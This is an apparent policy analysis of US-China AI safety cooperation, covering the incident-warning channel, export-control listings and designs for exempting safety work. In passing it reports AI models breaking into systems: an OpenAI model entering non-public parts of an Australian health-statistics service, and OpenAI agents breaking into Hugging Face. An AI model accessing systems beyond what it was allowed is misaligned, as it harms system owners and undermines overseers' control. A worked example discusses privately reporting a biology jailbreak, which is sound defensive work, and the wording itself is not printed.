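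The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. In the same interview Bessent limited it to "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version covers far fewer decisions, because armies make thousands of small ones for every major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

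It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue exchange planned for November took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and Xinhua did not mention it in its account of the leaders' meeting.

### What nobody has defined

The incident channel so far consists of a sentence in each government's text. According to EconoTimes, the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents call for a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one.

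Staffing matters because officials have failed to reach each other on earlier lines of communication. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In an AI incident, the person who answers would also need to understand a technical report or quickly find somebody who does. The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has explained which line an official should use if a model breaks into a military network.

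The threshold is just as uncertain. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American model had entered a foreign government's system, but the harm was apparently slight and the system was not Chinese. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether Beijing should have been told.

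Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. EconoTimes cites his argument and a suggestion from Kyle Chan of Brookings that the two sides begin by exchanging limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Chan's suggestion is more practical than a general promise to share information, but engineers often need the sensitive details to fix a problem.

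After a warning, the receiving government might investigate, help, keep the matter secret or do nothing. Bessent has promised only swift notification. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He also argued that the channel does not require strategic trust, only that both countries accept they are vulnerable. That is a fair point about sending a warning, but the government that receives one still has to believe it.

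The lists complicate warnings about dangerous models. If American officials warned Beijing that one of Zhipu's models could attack computer networks on its own, Zhipu would need the technical details to repair the model, but a private American warning to a listed company may require a licence. It is unclear from the September texts whether Beijing may pass the details on.

### Have listings and talks stayed separate?

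American pressure on Chinese AI companies has not stopped a summit so far. In June, after the Pentagon's new listings, the Chinese foreign ministry demanded that the United States "correct its wrongdoings" and the commerce ministry called for an immediate reversal, but Xi still went to Washington. On 8 September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless, but He Lifeng met Bessent 12 days later. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which also went ahead.

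Before Xi's visit, the consultants Wang and Overholt told clients in *China-US Summit Diplomacy Advances Despite Growing Technology Friction* that trade talks were advancing while the United States expanded its restrictions on Chinese AI models. Beijing did not respond to a new American tariff with one of its own, and kept discussing possible outcomes of the summit.

This is decent evidence that listings and talks can coexist, but it has a serious flaw, because Commerce was holding back more than 100 listings during the same months, reportedly to avoid a quarrel. The listings most likely to disrupt the talks may be the ones it withheld. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing was trying to forestall new American export controls. If so, Beijing may have tolerated the Pentagon's list because it was getting what it wanted on the Entity List.

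The two countries also use the same negotiators and documents for trade and AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchange on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the extension of earlier trade outcomes fifth and the AI dialogue seventh among the results of Xi's visit. A breakdown over trade could therefore easily spread to AI, even if no official intended it.

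There is no public evidence that either side raised listings in the AI talks. Neither government's September text on the AI dialogue mentions a list, and neither does Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent volunteered that a spying scandal involving the former head of Nvidia had not come up in Shenzhen, but his reported remarks don't address listings. Public accounts this short would probably leave out a private complaint. But both governments write openly about lists in their trade documents, so they most likely treat listings as a trade matter. Nothing suggests that either has offered to drop a listing in return for a safety commitment.

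### Would a listed company report an incident?

The channel connects governments, but most incidents happen inside companies, so Washington would hear of an accident at a Chinese laboratory only if the laboratory told Beijing and Beijing passed the news on. Many of the laboratories concerned are on American lists.

An honest incident report could supply evidence against the company that files it. Suppose DeepSeek finds during testing that a new model has broken into a power company's network. American officials would learn from its report that DeepSeek has a model with serious offensive abilities, while an Entity List entry for the company has been approved but not yet published. Zhipu has less to fear from such a report because it is already on the list. So the threat of a listing may discourage reporting more than a listing does, and Commerce has left more than 100 companies under that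 threat.

Beijing could order its companies to report. A listing would then mainly affect whether Beijing told Washington. But officials in Beijing would have other reasons to stay silent, including embarrassment and the wish to hide what Chinese models can do.

American officials have the same reasons to withhold information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident exposed both a failure of control and an impressive ability to attack networks. Any official would hesitate to describe such an event to a rival, whatever was on China's lists. The listings probably make candour somewhat harder, but most of the difficulty would remain if they were all removed. This argument rests on incentives alone, since neither government has yet announced a warning through the channel.

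A more basic weakness is that neither government has given companies a role. Lim and Kok identify the private sector as missing from the proposed alert system. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage. Requiring companies to report accidents to their own governments would help more than a hotline, because officials cannot warn each other about accidents they do not know about.

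Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may decide whether to extend the tariff truce. If they let it lapse on 10 January, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again and Commerce will lose its main reported reason for holding back the new listings. That would be the first clear test of whether the AI dialogue can continue without a trade truce.

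## Whether and how to exempt safety work

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September connects governments. An American researcher who wants to warn a listed laboratory directly, or to share a secret test with it, is still subject to export rules that were not written with AI safety in mind. Those rules make exceptions for published research, technical standards and security flaws in Huawei's equipment. Whether AI safety deserves an exception too depends largely on what the listed laboratory would receive.

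### The case for no exceptions

The best-known defenders of the listings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Representative John Moolenaar, were defending them in general, not rejecting a safety exemption, but their reasons would also count against one.

A more technical objection is that safety methods can make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour some cooperation, distinguish the risk that joint research could advance AI everywhere from the risk that it could help the country that is behind catch up. The US government has more reason to fear the second, since Chinese developers trail by only months. But a method helps China catch up only if Chinese laboratories don't already have it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more useful, yet developers in both countries have used it for years, so a joint study of its weaknesses would give away little.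 An exemption would have to exclude unpublished training recipes, because sharing them could reveal much that Chinese laboratories don't already know.

Lutnick's concern was that American technology would strengthen a rival's army. Even a method that looks purely protective may do so, since any army wants AI systems that reliably follow orders. But Americans are also safer if Chinese military systems don't malfunction. For the same reason, Kennedy's officials wanted Moscow to hear about the locks on American nuclear weapons. This argument supports sharing methods for preventing accidents, but not sharing a test that teaches people how to attack a network.

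Cooperation can also make a listed laboratory look respectable. A listing is partly meant to warn off foreign customers and recruits, and the laboratory can use joint projects with American universities to reassure them. This worry is reasonable, but a safety exemption would add little to the problem. A secret test brings a laboratory far less prestige than the public statements and joint papers that the law already allows, and a private warning brings it none.

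Moolenaar wants listings to put pressure on companies, and every exception reduces that pressure. But Zhipu and the Beijing academy lose much more from the lack of American chips than from the lack of American safety tests. It is also unclear what the pressure is meant to achieve when neither has a stated way off the list. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, goes further and argues that export controls only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The case for a safety exemption does not depend on that sweeping claim, and someone who wants to keep every chip control could still support the exemption.

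MacCarthy also sees a bipartisan consensus in Washington for tighter restrictions on Chinese AI companies, strengthened by the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive. He expected the official safety talks to continue despite this consensus. An exemption for named Chinese laboratories would be harder to defend politically, because members of Congress could attack it as a favour to companies that the government has called a threat.

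### The case for an exemption

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Open-weight models illustrate the shared danger, because a Chinese model could help someone in the United States make a biological weapon.

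Even when countries face a shared danger, much safety research does not require them to work together, because each can test and repair its own models. Cooperation is necessary when an American finds a flaw in a Chinese model, because only the Chinese developer can repair the next version.

Some former officials value contact for what it reveals about China. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she is unlikely to oppose controls. She said that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In an essay in China Focus, Yaqi Li likewise asks Washington to treat unofficial research talks as "intelligence, not concession". He wants Congress to make sure that research funding does not depend on avoiding Chinese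 partners.

Justifying an exemption as a way to learn about China has two problems: the Chinese side learns too, and the argument itself can discourage the Chinese side from cooperating. Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese laboratory that reads this has a good reason to keep its records closed, so politicians in Washington who promote an exemption as a way to gather intelligence may find that nobody in Beijing wants to use it.

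Supporters of an exemption also argue that flaws stay unrepaired when people are afraid to report them. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that listing dozens more AI firms, many without clear military ties, could discourage research and business collaboration. There is little evidence of AI flaws going unreported for this reason. The companies that raised the same fear about technical standards gave the Commerce Department no example, though unsent warnings would leave no record.

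Aviation is a better precedent. In its 2024 rule on standards, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that Russian and American aviation agencies both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets safety standards for civil aircraft. BIS called American participation crucial to air safety and stopped applying its export rules to the low-level technology that such work requires, whoever receives it. BIS made this change two years after Russia invaded Ukraine. But it was also considering the interests of American aircraft makers, and AI safety researchers have no industry of that size supporting them.

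### Which safety work leaks most

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical safety work against four risks of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
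| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Research infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

If minimal counts as 0, minimal to moderate as 1 and moderate as 2, the ratings across the four risks add up to 0 for protocols, 2 for verification, 5 for evaluations and 6 for infrastructure. Adding them this way treats all four risks as equally serious, which no government would do, but the result fits the paper's conclusion that protocols and verification are the easier areas.

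**Shared protocols** are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a report should contain. The main danger is political, because countries and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

**Verification methods** check a claim, for instance about how much computing power a training run used. They need not reveal anything beyond whether the claim is true. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security measures, and a dishonest partner could build a hidden weakness into the checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying people to find flaws in them.

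**Evaluation tools** range from nearly harmless to very sensitive. General software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, reveals little. Test questions about weapons reveal more, as do techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The paper mentions early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private, which could let a laboratory run a rival's test without reading it.

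The ratings omit alignment training, which probably belongs at the risky end. The data and recipes that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful to every customer, including an army. Findings about when this training fails are much safer to share than the recipes.

A second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars to identify where the two countries agree. It finds strong overlap on making AI systems reliable and on telling users how the systems work, but only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

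Siddiqui and colleagues propose a different forum for each subject. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and Track II dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI. This makes sense because it keeps the most sensitive subjects with officials who can judge what is secret. But the study measures where the two sides agree, not whether their discussions would leak secrets. Its documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and its account of the American position relies heavily on an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

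Together, the two studies make an exemption look less simple than its supporters suggest, because the safest work hardly needs one. Partners can already write protocols under the standards rule, which covers any document of rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, and they can do verification research in the open. An exemption would make the most difference to secret tests, where more information can leak. Private warnings are an important exception, because they are low-risk work that is legally doubtful today. They should reveal little, since they mostly describe a weakness in something the recipient made.

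### Five designs

The US government could make room for safety work in at least five ways.

| Design | Legal change | Likely users | What could leak | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion modelled on the standards rule | BIS takes low-level items outside the EAR when people release them for safety work | Anyone, including small non-profits | Ordinary test code and methods, with no record of who got them | Companies label normal product support as safety work |
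| General licence for safety exchanges | BIS publishes a standing permission with conditions | Companies and universities with export lawyers | Whatever the licence covers, possibly including more sensitive tests | A laboratory passes material on; Washington uses renewal as a bargaining chip |
| Guidance or advance rulings | None; BIS explains how existing rules apply | Universities and conference organisers | Nothing that the law does not already allow | Lawyers stretch a vague answer |
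| Neutral third-country host | None for the host's own tests; a licence for secret American ones | Laboratories that distrust each other | Tests and models stored on the host's computers | One side uses the host as a courier |
| Exemption in return for inspection | The committee that runs the Entity List changes a laboratory's entry | Probably very few laboratories | American tests, and details of Chinese data centres | Inspectors spy, or the laboratory shows them only its harmless work |

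BIS could adopt an exclusion or a general licence quickly. It issued the 2024 standards rule without asking for comments first, because export control law exempts it from the usual procedure. But a general licence would need careful drafting, because a licence exception works for a listed organisation only if that organisation's own entry allows it. BIS would have to amend each entry or write a rule that overrides them all.

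An exclusion would be harder to define for safety than for standards. A standards group publishes a document, so an official can check afterwards whether the work was real. "Safety" could describe almost any effort to make a model behave better. BIS could reduce this problem by requiring participants to publish their findings, except for details they may withhold because they would help an attacker.

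The inspection design would be the hardest to adopt in Washington, because the committee can change an entry only by unanimous vote. The United States already makes some chip exports conditional on inspection. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must review every shipment of advanced chips to China before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips match the licence application. This approach suits hardware, which a laboratory can examine before export, better than test files, which the recipient can copy.

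None of these designs would help Alibaba or Baidu much, because the Pentagon's list does not restrict exports. Both companies would benefit more from a standing waiver that lets Pentagon contractors run listed companies' models solely to test them.

### A warning about biological weapons

Suppose a tester at an American non-profit downloads an open-weight model from a laboratory on the Entity List. She discovers that when a user phrases requests in a certain way, the model gives real help with making a dangerous virus. She wants to tell the laboratory privately, so that it can fix the next version before criminals find the same trick. Her warning could include four things:

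1. A statement that the model's safeguards fail on biology.
2. The wording that makes them fail.
3. The model's answers, with her experts' notes on which ones are correct.
4. Advice on retraining the model.

The laboratory can produce the answers itself once it has the wording. The experts' notes are the most dangerous part because they show which instructions work and which are nonsense, and the laboratory can repair the model without them. A good rule would therefore let her send the statement and the wording but not the notes.

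She may also have to explain why the problem is serious. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also covers gambling and pornography. A laboratory that classifies the problem this way might only block a few words, whereas American testers would want it to find out whether the model gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere.

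**Under an exclusion like the one for standards**, she could send the statement and the wording the same day, without asking anyone. The exclusion would probably not cover the experts' notes, because the export rules control some know-how about dangerous viruses more strictly than ordinary technology. If BIS kept the publication condition, she would have to publish a summary after the repair, leaving out the wording. The weakness is that nobody in the government would know what she had sent, so officials could not easily tell an honest warning from technical help labeled as safety work.

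**A general licence** fits her case best. BIS could limit it to flaws in the recipient's own model, much as it limits the surviving Huawei permission to flaws in Huawei's equipment. It could ban expert notes on weapons and require her to keep a copy of the warning for inspection. She should not have to send it to BIS in advance, because the laboratory might then suspect that American officials would exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it. An American competitor could misuse the licence by sending an alarming report about a trivial flaw to delay a Chinese launch. However, the laboratory can check the wording itself.

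The licence has to last longer than the 90 days of the first Huawei permission. A 90-day licence would come up for renewal four times a year, probably during trade talks. If it lapsed, a tester who found a flaw the following week would have no licence, as is the case now.

**Official guidance** might help her before she has anything to report. Lawfare points out that American laboratories' own biosecurity tests can break export law even when run entirely in the United States, because many of the leading experts are foreign nationals, and it calls on the government to clarify the rules promptly. BIS could publish guidance stating that wording which defeats a public model's safeguards is not controlled technology. A cautious lawyer might then judge the chance of a penalty low enough to let her send the warning.

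BIS could also confirm that a researcher may wait 90 days for a repair and still count as intending to publish. That would settle the question for most ordinary flaws, but it would not help this tester, who never intends to publish the wording. A ruling on her case would help only if it came within days. BIS also cannot use guidance to permit what the regulations forbid, so if it decided that the wording was controlled technology, its answer would make her position worse.

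**A host in a neutral country** could rediscover the flaw. Li notes that Singapore's 2025 AI conference was acceptable to both sides. Suppose a testing institute there has its own biologists, and the American tells it only that the model seems weak on biology. The institute downloads the model, finds the wording independently and warns the laboratory using its own information, which is not American technology. But if she gives the institute the wording to pass on, she has sent it to the listed laboratory indirectly. The lawful version takes longer and requires scarce experts, and the institute might miss the flaw.

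A host would be more useful for planned joint tests than for urgent warnings. An American laboratory could place a secret test on the host's computers, a Chinese laboratory could place an unreleased model there, and both would receive only the scores. Washington would have to license the American test, and Beijing would have to let the model leave China. Both governments would also have to trust the host to keep out the other side's hackers.

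**Exemption in return for inspection** would help only if it were in place before she found the flaw. She could then send the wording through an agreed contact, and inspectors could later confirm that the laboratory had used it to repair the model. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to negotiate access, the Chinese government would have to approve it, and every agency on the American committee would have to agree. By then, anyone who had downloaded the model could have found the same wording.
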